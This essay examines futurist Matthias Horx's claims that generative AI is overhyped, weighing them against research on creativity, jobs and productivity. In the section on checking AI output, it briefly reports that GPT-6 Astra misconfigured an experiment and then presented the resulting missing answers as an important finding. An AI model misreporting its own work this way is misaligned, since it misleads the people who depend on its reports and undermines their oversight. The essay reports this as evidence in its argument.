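# Matthias Horx on ChatGPT and the generative AI hype since 2023

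## How Horx judged technology forecasts before ChatGPT

Matthias Horx is a German trend and futures researcher who writes books, gives lectures and advises companies on how societies and markets change. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, calls him the most influential such researcher in the German-speaking world in its *Kurzbiografie Matthias Horx*, and his own website uses the same description. Since ChatGPT made artificial intelligence an everyday subject, he has argued that the public overrates generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, as both a creative force and a way to save labour. He thinks more highly of analytical AI, meaning systems that find patterns or coordinate other systems, for example in drug research or power grids. Most of his reasoning is older than ChatGPT. He developed it while arguing against flying cars, household robots and the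 internet, and enough time has passed to check it in those cases.

Horx came to the field from journalism. In 1993 he and Peter Wippermann founded the Trendbüro in Hamburg, which, as Francis Müller explained in *Alles wird gut* (2003), observed social currents for large companies and turned them into marketing strategies. In 1998 Horx founded the Zukunftsinstitut ("future institute"). Horx Future's *Biography*, the timeline on his website, says it grew into a 40-person consulting firm specialising in megatrends, which are broad and long-lasting shifts such as globalisation. By the spring of 2024 he had started a new think tank, The Future:Project. He told the Austrian trade paper Textilzeitung (2024) that he did so because the megatrends were in crisis and his discipline needed other models. He also writes a free regular column on current topics, the *Zukunfts-Kolumne*.

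ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next in a text. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a passage.

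Hype is public expectation that exceeds what a technology delivers. Expectation and delivery both change, so a claim that a technology is hyped applies only to a particular date. Buyers of internet shares in early 2000 had fallen for hype, even though the internet later transformed retail and news.

### Trend and counter-trend

Horx's method starts from an analysis of forecasting errors. In *Prognostische Irrtümer (und ihre Gründe)* (2010), a Zukunftsinstitut paper, he says the most common error is to extend a trend in a straight line. Someone who knows that a development has gone from A to B assumes that C, the next point on the line, is the most likely future. This ignores what happens between B and C, as people react, adapt and learn, and politics and prices change.

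His model case is Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted at the end of the eighteenth century that population growth would lead to famines with millions of dead. Malthus could not imagine that his parameters would shift, but farm yields rose, birth rates fell, and the Industrial Revolution changed production. Technical progress caused some of these changes, and Horx's rule does not imply that technology will disappoint. A forecaster who assumes that machines will stay as limited as they are today is also extrapolating in a straight line.

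In the paper, Horx also points out that forecasters can overlook social change. He reproduces a 1960s picture of domestic life in the future, in which the kitchen is full of advanced equipment but the mother still runs it alone while her husband and children stand waiting.

From this criticism Horx developed the rule that every trend produces a counter-trend (*Gegentrend*), an opposing movement that grows out of the trend's own excesses. It is the second rule in his book *15½ Regeln für die Zukunft* (2019), and he later co-wrote *15 Gegentrends*, a book of cases. He told Textilzeitung, for example, that globalisation feeds nationalism and that permanent connection feeds the wish to be an individual.

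Printed books are his favourite illustration. In a spring 2015 interview, he told a Swiss printing magazine that people would still use paper books in 100 years, because the need for something they can touch is part of human nature (Knud Wassermann 2015, *Die digitale Entgiftung*). He returned to the example in a newspaper interview on 30 December 2024 (Josef Karg 2024, *Wir schießen gerne mit den alten Kanonen auf neue Phänomene*). Ten to twenty years earlier, he said, people had believed that printed books would soon disappear, yet publishers were printing hardly fewer of them, only different ones. He gave no figures. The example is still a good argument against assuming that a decline will continue to zero. But the survival of paper books did not reduce smartphone use, and a counter-trend of this kind can flourish for decades alongside a trend that keeps growing.

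The theory is a weak forecasting tool because it predicts resistance, which Horx can nearly always find, but not how strong the resistance will be or when it will reverse the trend. His forecasts about digital technology show the problem. In 2015 he told Wassermann that the digital revolution had reached its zenith, with 2014 as the key year, eight years before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2017 he expected the internet to change everyday life less in the coming years than it had before. In January 2019 he saw a tipping point ahead at which digital momentum would begin to waver, as Wassermann reported in *The post-digital age has already begun* (2019). His current lecture programme, Horx Future's *Themes*, still includes a talking point called "Digital Peak", on how the digital cycle passes its peak and loses the hype.

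### "The Strange Future" and the runaway narrative

Horx wrote *The Strange Future* (2017) for the magazine Monocle. A shortened German version, *Die seltsame Zukunft*, followed. He complains in the essay that the future never arrives as expected and yet always looks the same. People have never quite stopped imagining the flying cars and funny home robots of the 1960s and 1970s, and speakers at business congresses still promise newer versions of them.

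Horx explains the fixation on technology historically. In the 1990s futurism moved into marketing, where consultants such as the American Faith Popcorn gave attractive names to changes in consumer taste. Horx writes that such trends describe the present but are presented as descriptions of the future, and that a trend guru can never be wrong because he only declares what is new. He does not mention that he co-founded a trend agency in 1993. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis then fitted none of the standard models, and futurists split into doomsayers, motivational speakers and technological utopians. The utopians had the easiest material, because a simple line of technical progress can thrill and frighten an audience at the same time.

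It also protects the speaker. Horx argues that long-term technology forecasts can never be falsified, because if the predicted thing fails to appear, the forecasters "say it will just come later". He calls this the runaway narrative. Forecasters can keep postponing the date, so they never have to ask what was wrong with their models.

The essay then lists the standard contents of a talk about the future: chips under the skin, robots everywhere, fully automated houses, artificial intelligence that will come "over" us, cyberspace and self-driving cars. Horx regards the AI takeover as part of a repertoire. Futurists work in the entertainment business, he says, and become famous if people remember them, which depends on volume and suspense. His example is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence outgrows human control and understanding.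 Horx thinks Kurzweil is famous because the idea is fascinating, not because the singularity is on its way.

Horx had made the point about motives more sharply in 2010. In the Zukunftsinstitut paper he claimed, without giving a source, that about 75 per cent of published forecasts serve marketing or opinion-making. He also described a futurist employed by a telecommunications group who kept publishing studies that predicted an always-online life, including brain implants. This warning is useful to readers of AI forecasts, many of which come from people who sell AI, but it applies equally to someone who sells lectures on the end of the digital hype. A motive for making a prediction does not show that the prediction is false. The essay contains no argument about what machine intelligence might or might not become able to do.

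Horx's own list of overdue technologies is a fair test of the complaint about lateness. In his 2008 book *Technolution*, which he quotes in the 2010 paper, he asked what had happened to underwater cities, flying machines for shopping trips, helmets that teach a language in a second, drugs that keep everyone slim, voice-controlled houses and self-driving cars. He added that anyone who thought they only needed a little more patience would believe anything. The cities and the helmets are still missing, but three of the others did arrive later. Amazon began selling its voice-controlled Echo speaker in 2014, American regulators approved the weight-loss drug Wegovy in 2021, and Waymo now carries paying passengers in cars without drivers.

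So lateness alone does not discredit a forecast, and Horx seems to accept this in another text. In *Erfolgreiche Prognosen von Gestern* (2010), a collection of forecasts that succeeded, he praises the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, who left gaps in his periodic table around 1870 and predicted that chemists would fill them one day. Mendeleev gave no date, but his forecast was testable because his theory specified which elements were missing and what they would be like. Horx identifies a real fault in forecasts, but it is vagueness more than delay. His scorn is fair when a prediction that AI will "take over" doesn't explain what would count as a takeover or what would lead to it, but not when a prediction names a task and a level of performance and comes true five years late.

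Towards the end of the essay, Horx recommends the work of the American psychologist Philip Tetlock as a better practice. Tetlock tracks whose forecasts prove right and wrong, and has identified some 300 unusually accurate "superforecasters". Horx writes that they think in a more connected and self-critical way than the famous prophets and are careful about what they predict. A few lines later he says that futurism has always been about storytelling, and that a picture of the future should work like a mirror. These positions are hard to reconcile, because Tetlock's forecasters earned their name by making predictions that could be proved wrong, and a picture that works like a mirror can't be tested that way.

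### The 2017 interview on artificial intelligence

On 21 June 2017 the German testing company TÜV Nord published an interview with him, *Matthias Horx* (2017). Asked about the future of artificial intelligence, he called much of the talk "pure hype" and said people were peddling horror stories that eventually become as irrefutable as religious myths. This is the runaway narrative again, applied here only to AI.

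Here Horx did add a reason that concerns the machines. He said the debate confuses intelligence, the ability to operate logically, with consciousness. In his view, much of what matters most to people is beyond mechanical intelligence because it requires feelings, instinct, intuition and soul, which exist only in carbon-based bodies. Philosophers have not settled whether that last claim is true, and Horx did not argue for it. Even if it is true, it gives little reason to dismiss most warnings about AI, because they concern what systems can do. A program needs no feelings to do an accountant's work or break into a computer network.

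Horx did see uses for the technology. He said expert systems could take over driving, identifying standard tumours and controlling city traffic. His Tesla had convinced him that computers "really can learn to drive", nine years after he had put self-driving cars on his list of fairy tales. His views at the time broadly resembled his later position that analytical AI is useful and generative AI is overrated.

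In the same month, June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design ChatGPT is built on. Hardly anyone outside research laboratories had seen a language model by then, so Horx did not base his scepticism on them. He was therefore not merely reacting against the latest fashion, but he had also reached his verdict before the systems he later applied it to existed. It remains to be seen how much he adjusted it once he could try them.

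### The Facebook forecast

Horx was not always a sceptic. In a hostile but specific profile from 2003, Müller writes that Horx praised the new markets in *Smart Capitalism* (2001) just as they collapsed, and that he foresaw a symbiosis of human and machine. Müller's main charge is that whenever a promised future fails to arrive, Horx switches from futures researcher back to observer of trends and debunks what he had promoted shortly before. Horx has since admitted that he once promoted digitalisation uncritically.

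His best-known miss, however, came from underrating a technology. In 2010 he said that in five or six years nobody would be talking about Facebook any more. Karg raised this forecast in the December 2024 interview and suggested that Horx had perhaps been a little bit right, because Facebook had become mainly a place for older people. Horx laughed and conceded that he had been too fast, and also angry, and that one should hold back such statements when angry. He then suggested that Facebook had long outlived its time and said the forecast had come true, only much later.

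Anyone could check Horx's forecast that nobody would be talking about Facebook by 2015 or 2016, and it was wrong. In 2015 Horx was complaining to Wassermann about people with 100 friends on Facebook, and in 2017 he was discussing the "civilising of Facebook" with TÜV Nord. At the end of 2023 Facebook had about three billion monthly users, according to its owner, Meta. To call the prediction fulfilled, Horx had to drop the deadline and change "nobody will talk about it" to "its best days are over".

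"The Strange Future" forbids others to make this move. In Horx's favour, his 2010 forecast was short-term, dated and refutable, qualities he does not grant the forecasts of the singularity's prophets, and he admitted that he had been hasty. Only his defence of the forecast evades refutation. His admission of anger also fits his own catalogue of errors rather well, since the paper he published that same year warns against judging the future by one's own state of mind.

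His second answer to Karg was that futures research is less and less about forecasts with dates and more about understanding "spaces of possibility". He thinks some things remain predictable, such as climate change, which can be modelled fairly well even though nobody can give the exact weather in a Bavarian town four weeks ahead. The distinction is reasonable and would justify making fewer dated predictions about technology, but it is no defence of one he has already made. It is also hard to reconcile with a verdict as confident as "pure hype", which is itself a forecast that the technology will deliver less than people expect.

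## Whether language models can create anything new

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, Horx discussed artificial intelligence with Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then Germany's research minister, on episode 62 of the German government's podcast *Aus Regierungskreisen*. He said people should treat generative AI, which can talk the way humans do, differently from analytical AI, which he expected to have a very wide effect that hardly anyone would notice. Cancer researchers need analytical AI because they work with gigantic amounts of data. If Germany has two or three million small electricity producers, with solar panels on every house, it will need machines to coordinate the flows between them.

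Horx called generative AI a "stochastic parrot". The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had coined the term in 2021 for a system that strings pieces of language together by probability, without reference to their meaning. Horx said such a system could write love letters in two thousand variants to two thousand people in three seconds. He was still fairly open-minded about the technology. He said nobody yet knew how well it would work, and he didn't mind if a machine wrote the sports report that people had already written a hundred times, though he saw a danger for creative occupations.

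Horx's distinction between analytical and generative AI separates uses of AI better than it separates techniques. One of his examples of analytical AI was the discovery of new molecules, and chemists now do some of that with generative systems. RFdiffusion, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, designs proteins. Much like an image generator, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a structure remains. Some of the resulting proteins are new, in that they do not occur in nature, and the laboratory can make them and test whether they work. A generative system therefore already does some of the quiet, useful work that Horx praises.

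### The argument from cliché

Horx set out his case against machine creativity most fully in the March 2024 interview with Textilzeitung. His think tank had used AI to make pictures of the future for its publication "Beyond 2024". The interviewer, Lisa Hollogschwandtner, said the pictures showed little that was new and asked how much real progress AI brings.

Horx said the term "artificial intelligence" contains an error because people too often take intelligence to include creativity. The headline goes further and calls artificial intelligence itself an error. He described the machine as a "digital omnivore" that processes masses of texts and pictures and uses probability to work out a cliché. Anyone who asks it for the fashion of the future, he said, therefore gets a mush of past fashions, usually with borrowings from science fiction. He concluded that nobody designed AI to be creative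 or, therefore, to find creative solutions for the future. He said people reach the core of creativity when they go out into complex reality and let it inspire them, and that no machine can replace this.

The "Beyond 2024" pictures illustrate the argument. An image generator learns from captioned pictures which shapes, colours and materials go with which words. It has no photographs from 2050, only pictures that people once made of the future, so a short request for "the future" returns what many of those pictures have in common. The result is useless as a forecast, but it is a fair summary of what people imagine when they hear the word.

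But people do the same thing. Human illustrators drew the flying cars and home robots that Horx was tired of in 2017. To show that the machine is less original than a person, someone would have to give human illustrators the same brief and compare the results, and Horx mentioned no such comparison.

Others share Horx's suspicion. *Der Sprachsgebrauchsautomat*, a paper on what language models mean for German studies and the teaching of German, proposes that GPT replaces meaning with probability of occurrence, writes text that is literally average, and entrenches the mainstream. It also raises a risk that Horx doesn't mention, that the output could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If people publish average text and later writers and models learn from it, the average becomes more dominant. Schneider (2023) made conformism his main criticism of ChatGPT in *Die zermalmende Macht des KI-Konformismus*.

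The weak step is the one from probability to cliché. The probabilities in a language model depend on *everything that comes before the next word*. For a text of words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the probability is

P(text | request) = P(w₁ | request) × P(w₂ | request, w₁) × P(w₃ | request, w₁, w₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". After a vague request, the most likely words are commonplace. But after forty lines of an unusual argument, the most likely next line may be one that nobody has written, because nobody has written those forty lines before. The software also chooses partly at random among the candidates, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely words more or less frequent. Whether a system produces clichés therefore depends on the request, the setting and the training that shaped the probabilities, not just on its use of probability.

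Horx's view became firmer between 2023 and 2024 and then hardly changed. He expressed uncertainty in the August 2023 podcast but not in the March 2024 interview. When a newspaper asked him in December 2024 which trends were coming, he said an influencer might answer "Dubai chocolate or AI" and called such answers superficial (*Wir schießen gerne mit den alten Kanonen auf neue Phänomene*). In January 2025 he told Pfister (2025), in *Alles wird sich neu formen*, that people remain indispensable in emotional and complex matters, while AI is helpful where it works silently. His examples were again cancer drugs and the coordination of solar panels. He made all these statements before the mathematical results of 2026, so he could not have taken those results into account.

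### Recombination and later training

Critics of the parrot image can accept Horx's description of the machine and still reject his conclusion. Poems in German also recombine existing words, and proofs recombine permitted steps. The philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote about computers and creativity for decades, called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She counted unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one form of creativity. By that definition, a system that recombines old parts can be creative if it can find the rare combinations that are valuable.

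Imitating text is a poor guide for this search, because frequency in old texts is weak evidence of a new idea's value. Developers therefore add a second kind of training, reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a checking program marks each result, for example by running tests on software or comparing a calculation with the known answer. Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to correct results, including steps that were rare in the original texts. After enough rounds, the model's probabilities reflect what has worked as well as what people usually write.

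In March 2016, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, astonished professionals with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The part of the program trained on human games put the chance that a human would choose that move at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo played it because it had also learned from games against itself and had calculated that the move was good. AlphaGo is not a language model, but it shows that a system can start by imitating people and go on to make moves not found in the games it imitated.

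### Inventions that can be checked

In autumn 2026 language models produced results that no one would expect from Horx's 2024 argument. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each point of a network must get one of a fixed number of labels. Each link has a rule under which the label at one end determines the label at the other. If some labelling obeys all the rules, a computer can find one quickly by trying each label on one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when a few violations are unavoidable. His precise claim is that for any small numbers ε and δ, given enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labelling obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from networks where no labelling obeys more than a share δ. Most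 experts believe that no fast method exists for an NP-hard problem, meaning one at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can achieve even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. OpenAI also supplied a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Lean can certify that a proof is correct but not that it is original, so the claim of originality rests on her judgement. She knew the earlier attempts and would have been well placed to recognise a combination of them.

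The second case concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Since the 1990s computer scientists had known a method whose expected running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. For decades nobody knew whether a method without randomness could match it. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that does. According to their account, which Aaronson quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them. Their account is credible because researchers rarely understate their own part in a famous result.

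The model may have recombined known techniques, but if so, recombination is enough to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and "cliché" is the wrong word for the result. Horx's claim that nobody designed AI to find creative solutions may be true of the early language models, but it no longer describes what such systems can do.

These two results don't test one part of creativity, deciding which questions are worth asking, because Khot posed the first problem and generations of computer scientists posed the second. Models may be less inventive when the question is less clearly defined. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that leading models tended to reuse existing ideas in its own research tasks.

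### Originality in taste and culture

Fashion has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A coat is original and good if people come to see it that way, which may take years. Experiments on stories, essays and pictures support Horx's view much more than the mathematical results do, although the experiments differ in design and none of those described here tested the models of late 2026.

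Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) reports one of the clearest experiments on this question. The researchers asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, a second could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Six hundred other people then rated the stories. Stories from the third group scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than those written without AI, and weaker writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also roughly a tenth more similar to each other on the researchers' measure.

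Both findings can be true because they concern different things. A reader may find the idea in one story fresh, and notice only after reading a hundred that it keeps recurring. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of requests for a metaphor about time with a river. Any one user would get a decent metaphor, but about 600 out of a thousand users would get the same one.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. The models came from competing companies, so switching to another chatbot would not have given a user much more variety.

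A good part of the sameness that Horx blames on probability comes from later training on human ratings. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote alone, with help from GPT-3, and with help from InstructGPT. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, while OpenAI had further trained InstructGPT on human ratings. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed that training has this effect because people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, and the model learns their preference. When the researchers asked models for several answers with the probability of each, instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, which shows that the models can produce more variety than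 users normally see.

Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau tested what image generators produce without human direction. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), they had one program draw a picture from a short text and another describe the picture, then used the description as the next request, for 100 rounds. The starting texts were very different, but nearly every run ended in one of about twelve stock motifs, such as lighthouses or cities at night. This comes close to Horx's mush, but the set-up is extreme, because real users look at the pictures and reject the boring ones.

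Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee studied such users in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), using more than four million works by over 50,000 members of an online art platform. Among artists who adopted image generators, the subject matter of their pictures became less novel on average over time, while their most original pictures became more novel. Because the artists chose the tools themselves, the study is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. Still, its results count against the idea that the machine can only reproduce the past.

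Horx's claim is defensible only as a claim about how people use the models. Someone who types a short, open request and accepts the first answer will probably get something conventional, much the same as what everyone else gets. That is a good reason not to rely on such requests to design next year's collection or picture the future. His remark about going out into complex reality also has some merit, since the models made their discoveries in a field where tests can expose wrong ideas. In matters of taste, their training has relied largely on ratings from people who preferred what they already knew.

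## What generative AI does to jobs, productivity and investment

In August 2023, Horx warned on the Bundesregierung podcast that generative AI endangers some creative occupations. Demand for such work had grown enormously, above all in the large cities, and he thought the growth could now reverse. His warning seems to conflict with his view that the same systems produce only clichés, but much paid creative work does not have to be original.

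His example of the sports report that people have already written a hundred times resolves most of the conflict. A match report gives the score, the scorers and the turning point, and readers want it to be correct and quick. Product descriptions, stock illustrations and background music follow conventions just as closely. Customers who order conventional work lose little when a machine supplies it. A system that is good at producing average work therefore competes with everyone who sells such work, even if it poses little threat to the best.

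Customers on one large freelancing platform had begun to order less of this work before Horx spoke. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analysed about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and programming had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared. This is the kind of fall Horx feared, though salaried jobs may react more slowly because freelance orders are small and easier to stop.

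Few of these customers can have received professional-quality work from a machine in 2023. Such work was still rare in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as graphic design, animation, audio and architecture. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the work a professional delivered, and count it as a success only if a paying client would find it at least as good. When the index appeared, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, with up to 24 hours and a budget of 150 dollars per project. Its redesign of an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were still too crude for professional work.

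The index sets a high bar for replacement. A shop owner who used to pay 300 euros for a decent logo may accept a slightly worse one that costs almost nothing, and the designer still loses the order. But a designer who uses the system may win more orders. We therefore can't infer how many designers will lose their livelihood from the share of projects that a machine can complete alone.

Horx counted himself among the creatives who would have "big problems" with some things. He expected other things, such as personal presence and real emotion, to become more precious. Horx gives lectures, so he would benefit from this change, but his forecast can be tested. It would hold if pay for routine commissions fell while pay for live and personal work kept up with other wages. It would be wrong if both fell, or if routine commissions recovered.

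### Routine jobs, first jobs and care

Horx was much less worried about routine office work. In the podcast he compared AI with the industrial robots of fifty years earlier. Workers had feared for their jobs then, he said, but today people are glad that nobody has a ruined back at 50. He said AI would likewise assist accountants who have to put together endless columns of figures. He sees relief from tiring work as the core of progress.

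Danish data give this calm view some support. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers came from eleven occupations in which chatbots should matter, including accounting and journalism, and their answers were linked to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. However, the data end before companies widely used agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

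Newer American evidence is consistent with this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged the effects on the labour market "small and somewhat mixed". They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. German economists have also warned against panic. Görg (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz am Arbeitsplatz*, put "no apocalypse" in the title of his editorial. In MOZ's *Arbeitsmarktforscherin über KI*, the labour-market researcher Britta Matthes calls the idea that occupations will disappear a great misunderstanding.

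An occupation can survive while employers stop hiring beginners. In March, Merten (2026) reported in *Derzeit tappen viele Organisationen in die Effizienzfalle*, an interview for the business newspaper Handelsblatt, that more and more companies would rather invest in AI than in junior positions. AI increasingly does the work beginners used to do, such as researching figures, preparing presentations and writing minutes. Hans Rusinek, the organisational researcher she interviewed, wants employers to redesign first jobs so that newcomers help with the thinking instead of preparing material for others.

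When Horx compares generative AI with factory robots, he considers only how relief from tedious tasks affects people who already have the job. He overlooks beginners, who often learn the trade by doing those tasks. This omission also weakens his later advice to rely on practised teams, since a company that hires no beginners will have fewer experienced workers in ten years.

Horx said in the podcast that there are many activities computers can never replace and should never be allowed to, and he mocked the "data fetishists" who believe that robots could do away with human carers. Whether a society should leave old people to machines is a moral question that no engineering success would answer, but whether machines can do the work is a factual one, and experience so far favours Horx. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff in a Japanese nursing home try out a lifting robot, a robotic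 seal and a humanoid that led exercises. He reports in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) that the machines made extra work, because carers had to move, clean and supervise them. Horx's factual claim would be wrong if homes with robots needed far fewer hours of human care per resident and the residents stayed as healthy and content as before.

### Does correcting the output cost more than it saves?

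Horx told Pfister on 6 January 2025 that companies hear AI will let them manage with fewer staff and make everything more productive, but that this is often a fallacy. He said that improving and weighing up what the AI produces usually takes more effort than leaving the work to a practised team. The technology critic Jürgen Geuter made a similar argument in a September 2026 interview with the magazine Surplus, *KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit* ("AI means more work in the end") (Geuter 2026).

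A little arithmetic shows what the claim depends on. Let b be the time someone needs to brief the system, c the time to check the result, p the probability that the result needs repair, r the time the repair takes, and h the time the person would need without AI. On average, AI saves time if

b + c + p × r < h

If a person can do a task in 60 minutes, briefing the AI takes 5 minutes, and a bad result means starting again, which takes another 60. If checking takes 10 minutes, AI saves time as long as fewer than 75 per cent of results are bad. If checking takes 40 minutes, the limit falls to 25 per cent. Practised people need less time to do the task themselves and often have high standards, so they count more results as bad. By comparing AI with practised people, Horx therefore chose the case in which it is least likely to save time.

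A randomised trial published in July 2025 came close to his case. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who worked on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of which they expected to finish in an hour or two, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. Allowing for chance in such a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer.

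The developers did not notice the delay. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. This is a good reason to distrust both managers who report large savings from experience alone and Horx's "usually", for which he gave no figures. Part of the delay arose as he describes, because the developers accepted less than half of the code the tools generated and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output.

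The trial tested the tools of early 2025. Its organiser, the research organisation METR, began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the raw results this time pointed towards a gain. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The newcomers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

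METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they kept certain tasks out of the trial because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably drove away more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

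*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the same data and put the average gain at 6 per cent, rising to 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, though the reanalysis can't include tasks that nobody submitted. Horx's claim was true for experienced programmers using the tools he could have known in January 2025, but it was probably no longer true a year later.

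Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, but many other workers have no such check. Epoch AI tested models on a wider range of work drawn from its own jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff would have discarded every result or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

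One of the errors shows why checking can take a lot of work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what those models could do. A reviewer could not have found the mistake from the conclusions alone and had to check how the experiment was set up. By contrast, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work.

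In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported on a further round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. For now, people have to do much of the checking, as Horx assumed, because companies cannot simply leave it to another AI system. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge for its freelance projects passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's results, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent.

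But Epoch measured whether a model can replace an employee, while Horx spoke about the effort of repairing the model's work. A draft that meets 65 per cent of the criteria may need ten minutes of editing or a fresh start. To test Horx's claim, someone would have to randomly assign whole teams to work with or without AI for several months, count every hour from the first briefing to the accepted result, and have graders judge quality without knowing which teams had used AI. Horx said "usually", so he would be right only if the teams with AI needed more hours at equal quality for most kinds of work, not just for some tasks.

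### Productivity in the whole economy

Horx's doubts about savings began with digitalisation in general. In the August 2023 podcast he said that companies expect efficiency gains that often fail to appear, and that digitalisation had not yet produced the highly productive society that was promised. He added that firms in a deep crisis like to bring in a lot of computer equipment when the trouble is their culture or their lack of new ideas.

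The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer supports Horx's view in the case of Germany. In *Mit KI-Magie gegen den Fachkräftemangel?*, Pfeiffer (2026) writes that promises of higher productivity with fewer workers grew with every wave of digitalisation but hardly came true. About a decade ago, the media repeated estimates that machines could take over up to 80 per cent of manufacturing activities in Germany.

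The claim fits the United States less well. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that information technology drove a productivity boom there that temporarily interrupted the stagnation dating from the 1970s. The boom was already under way in 1998, when the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 the internet would prove no more important to the economy than the fax machine. Krugman judged a technology by its early effects, the same mistake Horx made about the peak of the digital revolution.

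Generative AI has so far done little for productivity. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on American productivity growth and attributed its recent acceleration mainly to causes that predate the technology. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, was slightly more hopeful in November. He believes that a small gain is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" (*The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, 2026).

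These findings agree with what Horx said in 2023 and 2025, but they are weak evidence for what he expects. He told the podcast that history's great transformations were always gradual, and that the Industrial Revolution needed hundreds of years of practice. By that standard, four years after ChatGPT is too early to call generative AI a disappointment. Firms also have to reorganise their work before speeding up one step raises their output. If a lawyer drafts contracts twice as fast but clients still wait three weeks for a signature, the firm completes no more contracts.

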